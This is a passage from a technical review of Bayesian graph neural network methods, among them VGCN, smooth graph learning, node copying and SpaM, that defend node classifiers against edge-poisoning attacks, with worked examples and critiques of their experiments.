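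The features affect the edge posterior only through the GCN. A lack of shared vocabulary between two linked papers lowers the edge's probability only if the edge makes the GCN worse at predicting a known label.

### Gradients through yes-or-no edges

Training by gradient descent requires the derivative of the ELBO with respect to each $\rho_{ij}$. But a sampled edge is either 0 or 1, and changing its probability from 0.25 to 0.26 usually leaves the sample unchanged, so the derivative through the sample is zero almost everywhere. Some estimators avoid this derivative, but their estimates vary a lot from sample to sample.

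VGCN instead uses a trick from Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, which other researchers devised at the same time under the name Gumbel-softmax. It replaces the yes-or-no edge with a number between 0 and 1. Let $\lambda = \rho/(1-\rho)$ be the odds of an edge, draw $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and compute

$$A_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln \lambda_{ij} + \ln U - \ln(1-U)}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

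The constant $\tau$ is the temperature. For an edge with probability 0.25, $\lambda = 1/3$. At $\tau = 0.5$, a draw of $U = 0.6$ gives the edge a weight of 0.2, and $U = 0.9$ gives it a weight of 0.9. At $\tau = 0.1$, the same draws give 0.001 and 0.99998. Lower temperatures push the weights towards 0 and 1, but at any temperature the weight exceeds one half exactly when $U$ is above 0.75, which happens a quarter of the time. All the randomness is now in $U$, and the weight is a smooth function of $\lambda$, so it has an ordinary gradient with respect to $\lambda$.

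The gradients are correct for the graph with fractional edges but biased for the original problem, where each edge is either present or absent. Maddison and colleagues also point out that the prior must take the same continuous form, since otherwise the penalty is no longer a KL divergence and the objective may not be a lower bound. Elinas and colleagues use such a prior, but VGCN's prediction formula keeps the fractional edges, whereas Maddison and colleagues return to discrete values at test time.

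Elinas and colleagues also trained a version with discrete edges. Without an input graph, the discrete and relaxed versions were about equally accurate, though the relaxed one converged much faster. On attacked citation graphs, the relaxed version performed better at every attack size, especially on Citeseer.

### What it costs to change an edge

The divergence between two coin flips has a simple formula:

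$$\mathrm{KL} = \rho \ln\frac{\rho}{\rho^{o}} + (1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{1-\rho^{o}}.$$

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If $\rho_1 = 0.25$, lowering an observed edge's probability to 0.01, which practically deletes the edge, adds 0.24 nats to the KL divergence. Raising an absent edge's probability from 0.00001 to 0.5 adds 5.1 nats, about twenty times as much.

For comparison, if deleting an edge raises the GCN's probability for one labelled paper's true class from 0.5 to 0.9, the first term of the ELBO gains ln 1.8, or 0.59 nats. That would pay for two deletions but for nothing close to an insertion. The cost of deletion depends on $\rho_1$:

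| Prior probability of an observed edge ($\rho_1$) | Cost of lowering it to 0.01 (nats) | Cost of moving it to 0.9 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | 1.32 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 4.50 | 0.14 |

In effect, $\rho_1$ sets how much the defender trusts the observed graph. At $\rho_1 = 0.99$, the penalty for deleting an edge is nearly as large as the penalty for inserting one in the example above, and justifying the deletion would take evidence from about eight such labelled papers.

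How much to trust the observed edges depends on the attack. If an attacker adds 500 edges to Cora, 91% of the observed edges are still genuine, but if the attacker adds 5,000, only 51% are. The defender doesn't know how many were added. Elinas and colleagues choose $\rho_1$ by accuracy on validation nodes, whose labels are clean but whose neighbourhoods come from the attacked graph. This is a sensible way to adapt, and it probably accounts for some of the method's strength.

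### Turning down the penalty

Elinas and colleagues do not always use the ELBO as it stands. They multiply the divergence term by a factor $\beta$, because otherwise the posterior can collapse to the prior and learn nothing from the labels. They try four values and pick one by cross-validation. Over all the attack experiments, Elinas and colleagues report these shares:

| $\beta$ | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
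|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of experiments | 32% | 35% | 21% | 12% |

So about two thirds of the selected models used a penalty at most a hundredth of its proper size. The effect is easiest to work out for a single yes-or-no edge with everything else fixed. Let $g$ be the change in the expected log-probability of the known labels when the edge is present rather than absent. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

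$$\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = \ln\frac{\rho^{o}}{1-\rho^{o}} + \frac{g}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is Bayes' rule with the other edges averaged out. Setting $\beta = 0.01$ treats each label as if it had come from a hundred independent observations.

Suppose a false edge lowers the GCN's probability for a labelled neighbour's true class from 0.9 to 0.6, so $g = \ln(0.6/0.9) \approx -0.41$. With $\beta = 1$, the edge's probability falls from 0.25 to 0.18, or from 0.99 to 0.985. With $\beta = 0.01$, it falls practically to zero from either starting point. With the same $\beta$, a gain of 0.2 nats would raise an absent edge's probability from 0.00001 to 0.9998.

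A reviewer worried that such small factors leave the prior with little influence. Elinas and colleagues reply in their supplement that the unscaled divergence can be several orders of magnitude larger than the label term, so it still matters when $\beta$ is tiny. Both can be true because the divergence is a sum over millions of pairs, and its total can be huge even when it hardly constrains any particular edge near a label.

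The scaling may not harm classification, since cross-validation would reject a value of $\beta$ that hurt accuracy, but it changes what the edge probabilities mean. With $\beta = 0.01$, a posterior of 0.001 for an edge doesn't mean that the edge has a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing given the data. Anyone who wants to use these probabilities to measure how suspicious an edge is would have to recalibrate them first.

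### Adding and removing edges

The main experiments use Cora, Citeseer and PolBlogs. Elinas and colleagues removed 500, 1,000 or 2,000 edges, or added 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000, and made ten attacked graphs for each setting. On the citation graphs, they trained on the usual 20 papers per class plus about half of the 500 validation papers. Cora therefore had roughly 390 training labels instead of 140, so the accuracies are not comparable with those from the standard setup.

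The seven baselines were:

- the GCN
- GraphSAGE, a GNN that aggregates over a random sample of each node's neighbours
- the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour
- the block-model network of Zhang and colleagues
- a Gaussian process on the graph (a Bayesian method without a neural network)
- LDS, which also learns a probability for each edge but has no prior in its objective
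- RGCN, a defence that reduces the weight of uncertain nodes

When edges were missing but the remaining ones were genuine, all the methods did well. VGCN and the block-model network led on Citeseer, and the methods performed similarly on Cora. The penalty calculation may explain why VGCN has no special advantage here, because to restore a lost edge it must pick out one pair among millions and raise its probability from 0.00001.

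Adding edges hurt every method, but VGCN held up best, with its widest lead at 5,000 added edges. Elinas and colleagues plot the results without listing the numbers. Across all seven settings, VGCN's accuracy seems to stay between about 68% and 76% on Citeseer and between about 74% and 86% on Cora, while the weakest methods on Citeseer drop to around 55%. VGCN's results also varied less from one attacked graph to the next.

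The fixed training and test nodes could have favoured one method by chance, so Elinas and colleagues repeated the citation experiments with random splits. Accuracy fell slightly for every method, but VGCN still did best when the attack added many edges.

Two features of the comparison favour VGCN. It was tuned over a grid of 192 hyperparameter combinations and trained for up to 5,000 passes over the data, while RGCN used its published defaults and at most 200 passes. Tuning on validation accuracy could also adjust VGCN's trust in the graph to suit the attack. LDS had a grid search too, so tuning doesn't fully explain VGCN's results, but it may explain part of the margin over RGCN.

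### An attack on something else

The attack came from *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2018). It targets DeepWalk, which learns a vector for each node based on which nodes appear together in random walks through the graph. The attack looks for edge changes that make these vectors as poor as possible, using an approximation from eigenvalue theory to avoid retraining after each candidate change. It uses no labels or features. Elinas and colleagues chose it as the easiest kind of poisoning for an attacker to carry out.

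That makes it a mild test for a GCN. Bojchevski and Günnemann checked whether the damage transfers to other models. On Cora, removing the 500 edges that their attack ranked highest (6.3% of all edges) lowered the GCN's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by 2.3%. On Citeseer, removing 500 (13.6%) lowered it by 8.6%. They tested transfer only with removed edges, so the results provide no direct evidence about added edges, where VGCN does best.

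The attack chooses which edges to add by ranking a random sample of candidate pairs. Bojchevski and Günnemann sampled 20,000. If Elinas and colleagues kept that number, the 5,000 edges they added were a quarter of the sample. About six in seven random pairs on Cora join papers of different classes, so edges like these would reduce homophily even without the ranking. The experiment may therefore test robustness to heavy random noise more than robustness to an adversary. The VGCN experiments don't show how the method would fare against an attack aimed at GNNs, such as Metattack.

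### Political blogs

On PolBlogs the advantage largely disappeared. The methods were close at every attack size, and the Gaussian process was slightly ahead when the attack added 2,000 or 5,000 edges. RGCN did best when edges were missing but poorly when there were extra ones. LDS was the weakest overall, and VGCN still had the lowest variance.

Without text features, each node's only input is its own identity. Elinas and colleagues suggest that LDS did badly because labels and graph structure alone don't contain enough information to fit so many edge parameters. VGCN has just as many, so the same reasoning should apply, but its prior may protect it by keeping edges near their starting values when there is little evidence to move them.

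The attack on PolBlogs was also lighter. A blog has 27 neighbours on average and gains about 8 from 5,000 added edges, while a paper in Cora has about 4 and gains nearly 4. PolBlogs also has only two classes, so about half of all random pairs of blogs are in the same class, and linking them does no harm. Bojchevski and Günnemann reduced DeepWalk's classification performance on this graph by more than 23% by adding 6% more edges. In Elinas and colleagues' experiment, all eight methods kept roughly 80% accuracy or better with 30% more edges, which again suggests that the attack is much more dangerous to DeepWalk than to GNNs.

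One reviewer thought the comparison somewhat unfair because the baselines had been designed and tuned for graphs with features, and Elinas and colleagues ran them without further adjustment. The results are so close that more tuning could easily change the ranking.

### Edges far from any label

The model can learn from the labels only about edges that affect the prediction for a labelled node. A two-layer GCN predicts a node's label using only nodes within two steps of it, so an edge between two unlabelled nodes that have no labelled neighbours has essentially no effect on the training objective. Fatemi, El Asri and Kazemi (2021), in *SLAPS*, called such edges "starved" and found that, with the standard training labels, they make up 48.8% of the edges in Cora, 65.2% in Citeseer and 91.6% in Pubmed.

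The formula above gives a starved edge a posterior equal to its prior, because $g$ is zero. Fatemi and colleagues recommend something like this in general, since pulling starved edges towards a prior graph is better than leaving them arbitrary. But VGCN builds its prior from the poisoned graph, so starved false edges and starved genuine edges both stay at $\rho_1$, and both affect the predictions for the test nodes around them.

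VGCN also cannot generalize from one part of the graph to another. Each pair of nodes has its own parameter, so if training lowers the probabilities of several false edges near labelled papers, it does not thereby lower the probability of a similar edge elsewhere. Elinas and colleagues tried a version with shared parameters, in which each node has two vectors of 100 numbers and an edge's probability depends on how well the vectors of its two nodes match. This version needed about 600,000 parameters instead of 4.5 million. Its accuracy was sometimes close to that of the version with separate parameters, but it was usually considerably lower and always more variable.

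Starvation was probably a minor problem in the main experiments. Fatemi and colleagues derive a formula for the starved share in a random graph. For Cora, it gives 59% with 140 labels, 23% with 390 labels, and about 8% with 390 labels and 5,000 extra edges. The corresponding figures for Citeseer are 76%, 42% and 22%. A defender with only 20 labels per class would be worse off than these experiments suggest.

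On Pubmed, by contrast, the formula gives a starved share of about 74% even with 250 extra labels and 40,000 added edges. Yet VGCN beat the GCN, GAT and RGCN there whenever the attack added edges, so something other than label evidence probably helped.

One candidate is how Elinas and colleagues fitted the model into memory. Pubmed has about 194 million node pairs, so they first split the attacked graph into 20 subgraphs and trained on one at a time, which leaves under 10 million pairs in total. The split discards every edge between subgraphs. They note that this puts VGCN at a slight disadvantage when the attack removes edges, since it loses genuine edges the other methods keep.

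The same split should help when the attack adds edges. Two randomly chosen papers fall into different subgraphs 95% of the time, and the splitting algorithm is designed to cut as few edges as possible, so it tends to keep dense groups of genuine citations together and cut the links between them. The split may therefore have removed a large share of the false edges before inference began. An ordinary GCN trained on the same 20 subgraphs would separate the effect of the split from that of the inference, but the comparison doesn't include one.

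### Do the false edges lose probability?

As evidence that VGCN finds false edges, Elinas and colleagues draw five communities from an attacked Citeseer graph, one in the main text and four in the supplement. They match each edge's opacity to its posterior probability and color an added edge red if that probability is at least one half. Very few added edges are red, even in communities where most edges are false.

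The threshold of one half may make the drawings misleading. For a run on an attacked Citeseer graph, the supplement gives the largest prior probability as 0.25, so every observed edge, genuine or false, started well below the threshold. A model that learned nothing would leave them all at 0.25, and its drawing would have no red edges. If the drawings come from a run with the same prior, the few red edges are false edges whose probability the model raised, rather than ones it failed to lower.

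In that run, 9,504 probabilities changed noticeably from the prior, with plotted changes ranging from about −0.2 to about 0.6. Elinas and colleagues don't report the changes separately for genuine and added edges, so the count is weak evidence of how well the method detects added edges.

Some of the changes may not reflect evidence. The relaxed prior and posterior have separate temperatures, $\tau_o$ and $\tau$, and the divergence between them is smallest when $\ln\lambda/\tau = \ln\lambda^{o}/\tau_o$. If the temperatures differ, the two probabilities are not equal at that minimum. With $\tau = 0.66$ and $\tau_o = 0.5$, both in the grid that Elinas and colleagues searched, the divergence penalty alone would lower an edge's probability from 0.25 to about 0.19, whether the edge is genuine or false.

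A better check would compare the posterior probabilities of added and genuine edges in the same graph. The released code, *Variational Graph Convolutional Networks*, includes an example script for an attacked Citeseer graph, so the comparison would take little work.

A low prior can protect a node even if the model assigns every edge the same probability. In the earlier example, a paper has three genuine neighbours and two false ones, and the average is 0.33 if all five edges count. If each edge is instead present independently with probability 0.25, the mean over sampled graphs is 0.64. It rises because the paper's own features count in every sample, while each neighbour appears in only a quarter of them, and both false edges are missing from 56% of the samples. With $\rho_1 = 0.99$, the mean stays at 0.33. Some of VGCN's robustness could therefore come simply from giving all edges less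 weight. Testing an ordinary GCN that drops three quarters of the edges at random would show how much, and this is the baseline most clearly missing from the experiments.

### When there is no graph

Elinas and colleagues also tested VGCN on Cora and Citeseer with the citations removed. They built the prior from a substitute graph that linked each paper to the 10 or 20 papers with the most similar text. VGCN beat every baseline on Citeseer and was marginally ahead on Cora, with accuracies a little above 70%. A network that uses no graph reaches 58.4% on Citeseer and 59.1% on Cora.

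A poisoning attacker who can change only citations cannot affect a graph built from text. On Cora, the real citations still seem worth using, since VGCN appears to be more accurate with the citation graph, even with 5,000 false edges added, than with the text graph. On Citeseer, the two accuracies look much closer. The model could easily use a prior that combined both graphs and gave more weight to citations between similar papers, but Elinas and colleagues did not try one.

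### Cost, independence and later work

The number of parameters grows with the square of the number of nodes. A graph with a million nodes has about 500 billion pairs, and storing one four-byte number for each would take 2 terabytes. The relaxation also requires more computation, because every pair gets some positive weight and the GCN has to average over all the other nodes instead of a few neighbours. As one of the reviewers noted, a node that arrives after training has no edge parameters, so the method works only when the whole graph is available in advance.

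The independence assumption causes a different error. Suppose a labelled paper has two suspicious edges, and the GCN classifies it correctly if either is removed. The evidence then supports "at least one of these edges is false", which independent edge probabilities can't express. The optimiser can remove one edge more or less arbitrarily, or lower both probabilities by an intermediate amount. Elinas and colleagues remark that small changes to different edges "compete with each other to explain the data", and blame this for the difficulty of training the discrete version.

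More recent methods keep parts of this design. *RGDM* (2026) uses the same kind of relaxation to learn a mask that multiplies the observed adjacency matrix, and gradually removes adversarial edges during training. The mask can delete edges but not add them, which may matter little because VGCN can rarely add edges either. *Gumbel-MPNN* (2025) rewires graphs with a Gumbel-softmax and includes a noise test on Cora, but it trains on the clean graph and adds the noise edges only at test time, which is closer to evasion than to poisoning.

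Ren and Wu return to yes-or-no edges in *Discrete Structure Augmentation for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2026). They learn the graph structure and the GCN together using variational expectation-maximisation, which alternates between updating the distribution over the hidden variables and updating the network. VGCN places uncertainty only on the edges and takes the features and labels as correct. *Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies* (2025) drops that assumption and uses variational inference to model noise that spreads between features, edges and labels. For instance, a fake account with an invented profile will also attract misleading links. The paper's benchmarks simulate this kind of noise rather than an attacker trying to defeat the model.

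## Three other models of the hidden graph: smooth graphs, node copying and signed edges

VGCN can't apply what it learns about one edge to a similar edge elsewhere, and the block model discards nearly all the real citations. Three other models make different compromises. One builds a new graph that joins nodes with similar content and surroundings. Another gives each node the neighbours of a similar node. The most recent, from 2026, keeps the observed edges but lets some of them count as evidence against a class.

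### A graph fitted to distances

Pal, Regol and Coates (2019), in *Bayesian Graph Convolutional Neural Networks Using Non-Parametric Graph Learning*, assume that the true graph is smooth, meaning that it joins nodes that are close to each other by some measure of distance. They call the model non-parametric because it has no communities or other fixed building blocks. The unknown is a symmetric matrix $A$ of non-negative edge weights, and the method chooses the one that minimises

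$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,d_{ij} \;-\; \alpha\sum_i \ln s_i \;+\; \kappa\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^2, \qquad s_i=\sum_j A_{ij}.$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between nodes $i$ and $j$, $s_i$ is the total weight of node $i$'s edges, and $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ are positive constants. The first term comes from the likelihood and penalises weight on distant pairs. The other two terms are the prior. The first term alone would favour an empty graph, but the second prevents this because $-\ln s_i$ goes to infinity as a node loses its last edge. The third penalises large weights, so a node spreads its weight over several neighbours instead of putting it all on the nearest.

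Setting the derivative for a single pair to zero shows which edges appear:

$$A_{ij}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{1}{2\kappa}\left[\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{1}{s_i}+\frac{1}{s_j}\right)-d_{ij}\right]\right).$$

A pair of nodes gets an edge only if the distance between them is below a cutoff, which is higher for poorly connected nodes. If $\alpha=\kappa=1$ and both nodes have a total weight of 1, the cutoff is 1. A pair at distance 0.2 then gets an edge weight of 0.4, and a pair at distance 0.8 gets 0.1.

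The observed edges do not appear in this formula. A false edge can affect the result only by changing the distances, which Pal and colleagues define as

$$d_{ij}=\|e_i-e_j\|^2+\frac{\delta}{|N_i||N_j|}\sum_{k\in N_i}\sum_{l\in N_j}\mathbf{1}[\hat c_k\neq\hat c_l].$$

The vector $e_i$ is an embedding of node $i$, a short summary of its features and position in the observed graph. It comes from a graph variational autoencoder, a network trained to predict edges from such summaries. The set $N_i$ contains node $i$ and its observed neighbours, and $\hat c_k$ is the class that an ordinary GCN predicts for node $k$. The constant $\delta$ gives the two terms the same maximum.

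Apart from $\delta$, the second term is the chance that two papers, one drawn at random from each neighbourhood, have different predicted classes. Suppose two papers belong to different classes, each has three neighbours of its own class, and the GCN classifies them all correctly. The chance is then 1. If an attacker joins the two papers, each neighbourhood contains four papers of one class and one of the other, and the chance falls to 17/25, or 0.68. That is still a large distance, and each paper has hundreds of closer candidates in its own class, so the pair is unlikely to get an edge.

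Several false edges are more dangerous. If the attacker uses the degree-plus-two budget common in tests of Nettack to join the first paper to five papers of the same wrong class, its neighbourhood has four papers of its own class and five of the wrong class. The chance of a mismatch is now 0.56 with a typical paper of its own class and 0.44 with a typical paper of the wrong class, so the inferred graph will tend to place it among papers of the wrong class, even though the GCN has classified every paper correctly.

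### Only one graph

A full Bayesian method would draw many graphs from the posterior. Pal and colleagues consider this too much computation, because the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of nodes, so they use only the most probable graph. In the longer 2020 version, they describe this as approximating the posterior by a point mass at its mode. They train a GCN with dropout on that one graph and average the predictions over several sets of weights. The spread of the predictions therefore reflects uncertainty about the network's weights but essentially none about the edges.

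The edge weights can't fill this gap, because a weight of 0.1 is a strength, not a 10% chance that the edge exists. Rerunning the inference from a different starting point wouldn't help either, because the objective is strictly convex and so has exactly one best graph for any given set of distances. Under attack, the most important uncertainty is whether the distances are right, since the autoencoder and the GCN both train on the poisoned graph, but the model treats the distances as known.

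The false edges also return at prediction time, because the prediction formula applies the trained weights to the observed graph. The method could still help against a global attack like Metattack, which does most of its damage through the trained weights, but it offers much less protection to a single target whose neighbourhood the attacker has changed.

Pal and colleagues tested the method on clean graphs, without an attack, and it worked well when labels were scarce. With the fixed split and 5 labels per class, they report gains over the GCN of 1.6 points on Cora and 3.6 on both Citeseer and Pubmed. With 20 labels per class, the method lost 1.3 points on Cora but gained 1.8 on Citeseer and 0.3 on Pubmed, where the block-model version had lost 2.3. It corrected more of the GCN's errors on papers with few citations than on well-connected ones.

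The model also needs little computation for its kind. An approximate nearest-neighbour search limits the candidate pairs, so the computation grows as $N\log N$ for $N$ nodes instead of $N^2$. And the model doesn't need an observed graph. *Bag Graph* (Pal, Valkanas and colleagues, 2022) uses it to infer links between groups of data items when no graph is available, explicitly assuming homophily. A defender could do something similar by computing the distances from the papers' text alone, which would keep an attacker's edges out of the training graph.

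### Borrowing another node's neighbours

Node copying produces many graphs instead of one. In the original 2019 version, Pal and colleagues first train an ordinary GCN to predict a class for every node. To sample a graph, they replace each node's neighbours with those of a random node in the same predicted class, except that with a small probability $\epsilon$ the node keeps its own neighbours. Each node's features stay the same. They then train a GCN with dropout on each sampled graph and average the predictions, as in the block-model method.

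Node copying assumes that similar nodes have similar neighbourhoods. Because it copies whole neighbourhoods, it keeps structure that models with independent edges lose. In 2022, Regol and colleagues compared sampled graphs with the originals, this time choosing each replacement from the five nodes with the closest embeddings. On Cora, the average degree was 3.5 in the samples and 3.9 in the original, the best-connected paper had 105 neighbours instead of 168, and 18.4% of edges crossed classes instead of 19.6%. In graphs from three autoencoder models, adjusted to produce the right number of edges, the best-connected paper had at most 24 neighbours and at least 34% of edges crossed classes.

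*Neighborhood Random Walk Graph Sampling for Regularized Bayesian Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) criticises node copying for creating dense neighbourhoods that encourage overfitting, and for using a fixed $\epsilon$ that ignores the structure of the graph. The figures for Cora don't support the first objection, at least for copying between close embeddings. The second is fair, but it concerns a setting that Regol and colleagues later dropped.

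Regol and colleagues also link the two methods. They prove that if a block model generated the observed graph, and nodes copy only within their true class, then each edge in a sampled graph has the same probability as in the block model. They also claim that the edges are independent, but their proof omits the case where two nodes copy the same third node and end up with identical neighbourhoods. This flaw is small because the method's purpose is to preserve realistic structure.

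Preserving structure is a disadvantage when the structure is poisoned. Suppose the attacked paper is one of 400 with the same predicted class. Each of the 400 copies its neighbours with probability 1/400, so on average one paper per sampled graph inherits the false edges. Sampling therefore moves the false edges from the target to a random paper without reducing their average number. This keeps the false edges of a targeted attack away from the target during training, but if a global attack has lowered the homophily of the whole graph, the samples will reproduce the lower homophily.

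On clean data, the method is about as accurate as the other two Bayesian versions. With the fixed split and 5 labels per class, Pal and colleagues report gains over the GCN of 0.7 points on Cora, 6.0 on Citeseer and 1.5 on Pubmed. With 20 labels per class, the method is within about a point of the GCN on all three. When Regol and colleagues removed every edge that touched a test node, the method beat the GCN by 5.2 points on Cora and 6.2 on Citeseer. The prediction formula again uses the observed graph, in which these test nodes have no neighbours, so the gain seems to come from better-trained weights.

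### Repairing one attacked node

Regol, Pal and Coates (2020), in *Node Copying for Protection Against Graph Neural Network Topology Attacks*, used node copying to defend individual nodes. Their method trains a GCN once, on the poisoned graph. For each attacked node, it finds the ten nodes with the closest embeddings, places the attacked node's features at each of those positions in turn, and averages the ten predictions. In the 2022 version, the attacked node stays in place and receives the similar nodes' neighbours, which has much the same effect.

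In the earlier example, a paper has three neighbours of its own class, and each paper has a feature of +1 or −1. The attacker removes two of the neighbours and adds two from the other class, so the average over the paper and its neighbours falls from 1 to 0. The defence then finds three similar papers. Two are of the right class, with three neighbours at +1 each, and one is of the wrong class, with three neighbours at −1. With each one's neighbours in place of its own, the attacked paper has averages of 1, 1 and −0.5, and their mean is 0.5.

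The defence can tolerate some similar papers from the wrong class because the attacked paper's own features count at every position. In this example, the mean stays positive as long as more than a third of the similar papers belong to the right class. A simpler method that assigned the attacked paper their majority class would need more than half. An ablation by Regol and colleagues also favoured copying the features. On Cora, with 10 labels per class and half of each target's neighbours replaced, copying the features gave 56.2% accuracy, while averaging the similar nodes' own predictions gave 44.2%, which was worse than doing nothing.

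In the 2022 tests, Regol and colleagues attacked 40 random nodes per trial, with 20 training labels per class, and averaged the results over 50 trials. They used three kinds of attack. The targeted version of DICE replaced 50% or 75% of a target's same-class neighbours with random nodes from other classes. Nettack made as many changes as the target had neighbours, and FGA made 20. The comparison includes GCN-SVD, a defence that replaces the adjacency matrix with a rank-50 approximation. The table gives percentage accuracy on the attacked nodes.

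| Attack | Cora: GCN | Cora: GCN-SVD | Cora: copying | Citeseer: GCN | Citeseer: GCN-SVD | Citeseer: copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, 50% | 53.4 | 51.1 | 57.5 | 45.5 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| DICE, 75% | 31.9 | 35.9 | 38.3 | 30.5 | 36.3 | 37.6 |
| Nettack | 13.6 | 41.7 | 40.5 | 11.8 | 34.4 | 31.6 |
| FGA | 69.8 | 57.2 | 70.2 | 54.6 | 39.4 | 55.8 |

Nettack is an optimised poisoning attack rather than random noise, and the improvement against it is large, about 27 points on Cora and 20 on Citeseer. However, about 60% of the Cora targets remain misclassified. The tie with the GCN under FGA is not much evidence of robustness, because the attack probably wasn't working properly in this setup. A gradient attack with 20 changes per target should do far more harm than random swaps, but the undefended GCN did much better against FGA than against DICE.

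The defence also assumes that the defender knows which nodes are under attack. A defender who knows this could more simply ignore those nodes' edges and classify them from their features. In the 2020 experiments with 10 labels per class, a features-only network classified 48.9% of the Cora targets correctly. Copying beat it when the attacker replaced half of the neighbours, but reached only 39.3% when the attacker replaced three quarters. On Pubmed, the features-only network was more accurate even when half were replaced, at 65.8% against 63.3%. With 20 labels per class, Kipf and Welling's network without edges reached 55.1% on Cora, well above the 40.5% that copying achieves after Nettack, although the test nodes differ. Copying seems most useful when an attack has corrupted only part of a neighbourhood, or when the features are poor.

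In *Detection and Defense of Topological Adversarial Attacks on Graphs*, Zhang, Regol and colleagues (2021) propose two tests for the detection step that the defence needs. A threshold test flags single nodes under targeted attack. A kernel two-sample test, which compares two sets of observations to decide whether they come from the same distribution, is used to judge whether an attacker has corrupted a given group of nodes. They also apply their detection method to a network of Bitcoin transactions. When a detector selects the nodes to copy, the defence will miss some targets and process some nodes that were not attacked. Regol and colleagues expect processing these extra nodes to do little harm, since copying usually leaves a correct prediction unchanged.

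The embeddings also come from the poisoned graph, which is another weakness. If the attacker links a target to many papers of one wrong class, the autoencoder will tend to move the target's embedding towards theirs, and the ten most similar nodes may then belong mostly to that class. Regol and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using a similarity measure that ignores the edges if the attack seems too strong.

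### Edges that count against a class

All the methods so far rely on homophily, which some graphs barely have. In Texas, a small benchmark of 183 university web pages, only 6% of links join pages of the same class, so a model that removed cross-class links would remove almost all of the graph's links.

Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Bayesian Message Passing under Structural Uncertainty*, let each observed edge be positive (+1), negative (−1) or absent (0). Node pairs without an observed edge stay at 0. Their network, SpaM, therefore can't restore edges that an attacker has removed, but its computation grows with the number of edges rather than node pairs. They ran it on a patent network with 2.9 million nodes, far more than VGCN can handle.

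To infer the states, SpaM uses a GCN to turn the observed graph, features and known labels into a vector for each node. A second, small network takes the vectors of an edge's two nodes and outputs a probability for each state. All edges share this network, so labels in one part of the graph can change the edge probabilities in another. Given these probabilities, the states of different edges are independent, as in VGCN, and training again uses Gumbel-softmax samples. At prediction time, SpaM draws 5 to 10 signed graphs and averages the class probabilities.

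For each sampled graph with states $z_{ij}$, the new representation of node $i$ is

$$h_i' = W_o\Big(\sum_{j:\,z_{ij}=+1} a_{ij}v_j \;-\; \gamma\sum_{j:\,z_{ij}=-1}|a_{ij}|\,v_j\Big)+b.$$

The vector $v_j$ is neighbour $j$'s message, $a_{ij}$ is the weight on that message, and $\gamma$ is usually 1. The parameters $W_o$ and $b$ are learned. A positive edge adds the neighbour's message and a negative edge subtracts it.

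Suppose there are three classes, and each page's message is 1 in the position for its own class and 0 elsewhere. A page of class 1 links to one page of class 2 and one of class 3. Averaging the three messages gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which doesn't distinguish between the classes. If both edges are negative with coefficients of 1, the result is (0, −1, −1), and class 1 has the highest score. If both neighbours were of class 2, the result would be (0, −2, 0), which rules out class 2 but leaves classes 1 and 3 tied. So a negative edge gives some information about the class, but usually less than a positive edge would, especially when there are many classes.

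Choi and colleagues support this with a calculation on a simplified random graph. If cross-class edges occur at rate $p_{\text{out}}$, subtracting their messages widens the gap between two classes' average representations in proportion to $p_{\text{out}}$, whereas adding them would narrow it. Their published formula multiplies this effect by $C-2$ for $C$ classes, so the effect would vanish with two classes. But that factor doesn't follow from their starting equation, and without it the argument also holds for two classes.

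The coefficients are a separate filter. SpaM looks for a few neighbours whose messages can together reconstruct a target vector $t_i$, which is computed from node $i$'s own representation:

$$\min_{a_i}\;\Big\|t_i-\sum_j a_{ij}v_j\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|a_{ij}|.$$

With one neighbour, the best coefficient is exactly zero whenever $|v_j\cdot t_i|\le\lambda/2$, so a neighbour whose message has little in common with the node's own vector contributes nothing. Solving this problem exactly for every node would be slow, so SpaM approximates the solution with a small neural network, which doesn't guarantee exact zeros.

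SpaM had the highest accuracy on eight of nine benchmark graphs with little homophily, and was 0.2 points behind the best method on the ninth. On Texas it reached 83.8%, compared with 57.0% for the GCN and 76.7% for the best competitor. It also did well on citation graphs, with 83.1% on Cora against 81.4% for the GCN, so allowing negative edges doesn't seem to hurt when most edges are helpful.

Some of this comes from modelling the uncertainty. On Texas, the full posterior was about 4% more accurate than a version that used a single sign for each edge, and about 7% more accurate than one with no posterior. These figures are rough because Texas is small, and 4% of it is at most about seven pages. On the large graphs, most of the benefit from averaging came from the first four samples.

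There is much less evidence about attacks. Choi and colleagues tested SpaM's robustness only on Texas and compared it only with the GCN and GAT. They deleted up to 60% of the edges at random, added noise to the features, and ran an "adversarial" test in which an attacker repeatedly added or deleted edges within a budget. SpaM's accuracy fell more slowly than that of the other two models in all three tests. The third test goes beyond random noise, but it can't count as evidence about optimised poisoning because they don't name the attack, say which model it targeted, or say whether they retrained the networks afterwards.

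Texas is also an odd choice for testing a defence against false edges. Attacks on Cora work largely by adding edges between classes, but 94% of the links in Texas already cross classes, so adding more would hardly change its structure. The GCN and GAT are also weak on this graph before any attack. The comparison leaves out existing defences, the block-model network and VGCN. (Choi and colleagues mistakenly describe the block-model network as treating the graph as fixed.) Testing SpaM against Metattack or Nettack on a citation graph would be more informative.

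### One false edge under each model

Suppose an attacker adds one edge between papers A and B, which belong to different classes. The papers may have nothing in common, or they may share much of their vocabulary, like a machine learning paper on genetics and a biology paper that uses machine learning.

| Model | A and B are dissimilar | A and B are similar |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth graph | The distance stays large, so the training graph almost certainly leaves the edge out | The label term should still keep them apart, unless the GCN puts them or their neighbours in the same class |
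| Node copying, Bayesian version | The edge usually moves to another paper with A's predicted class | The same, because copying depends on predicted classes and not on the edge itself |
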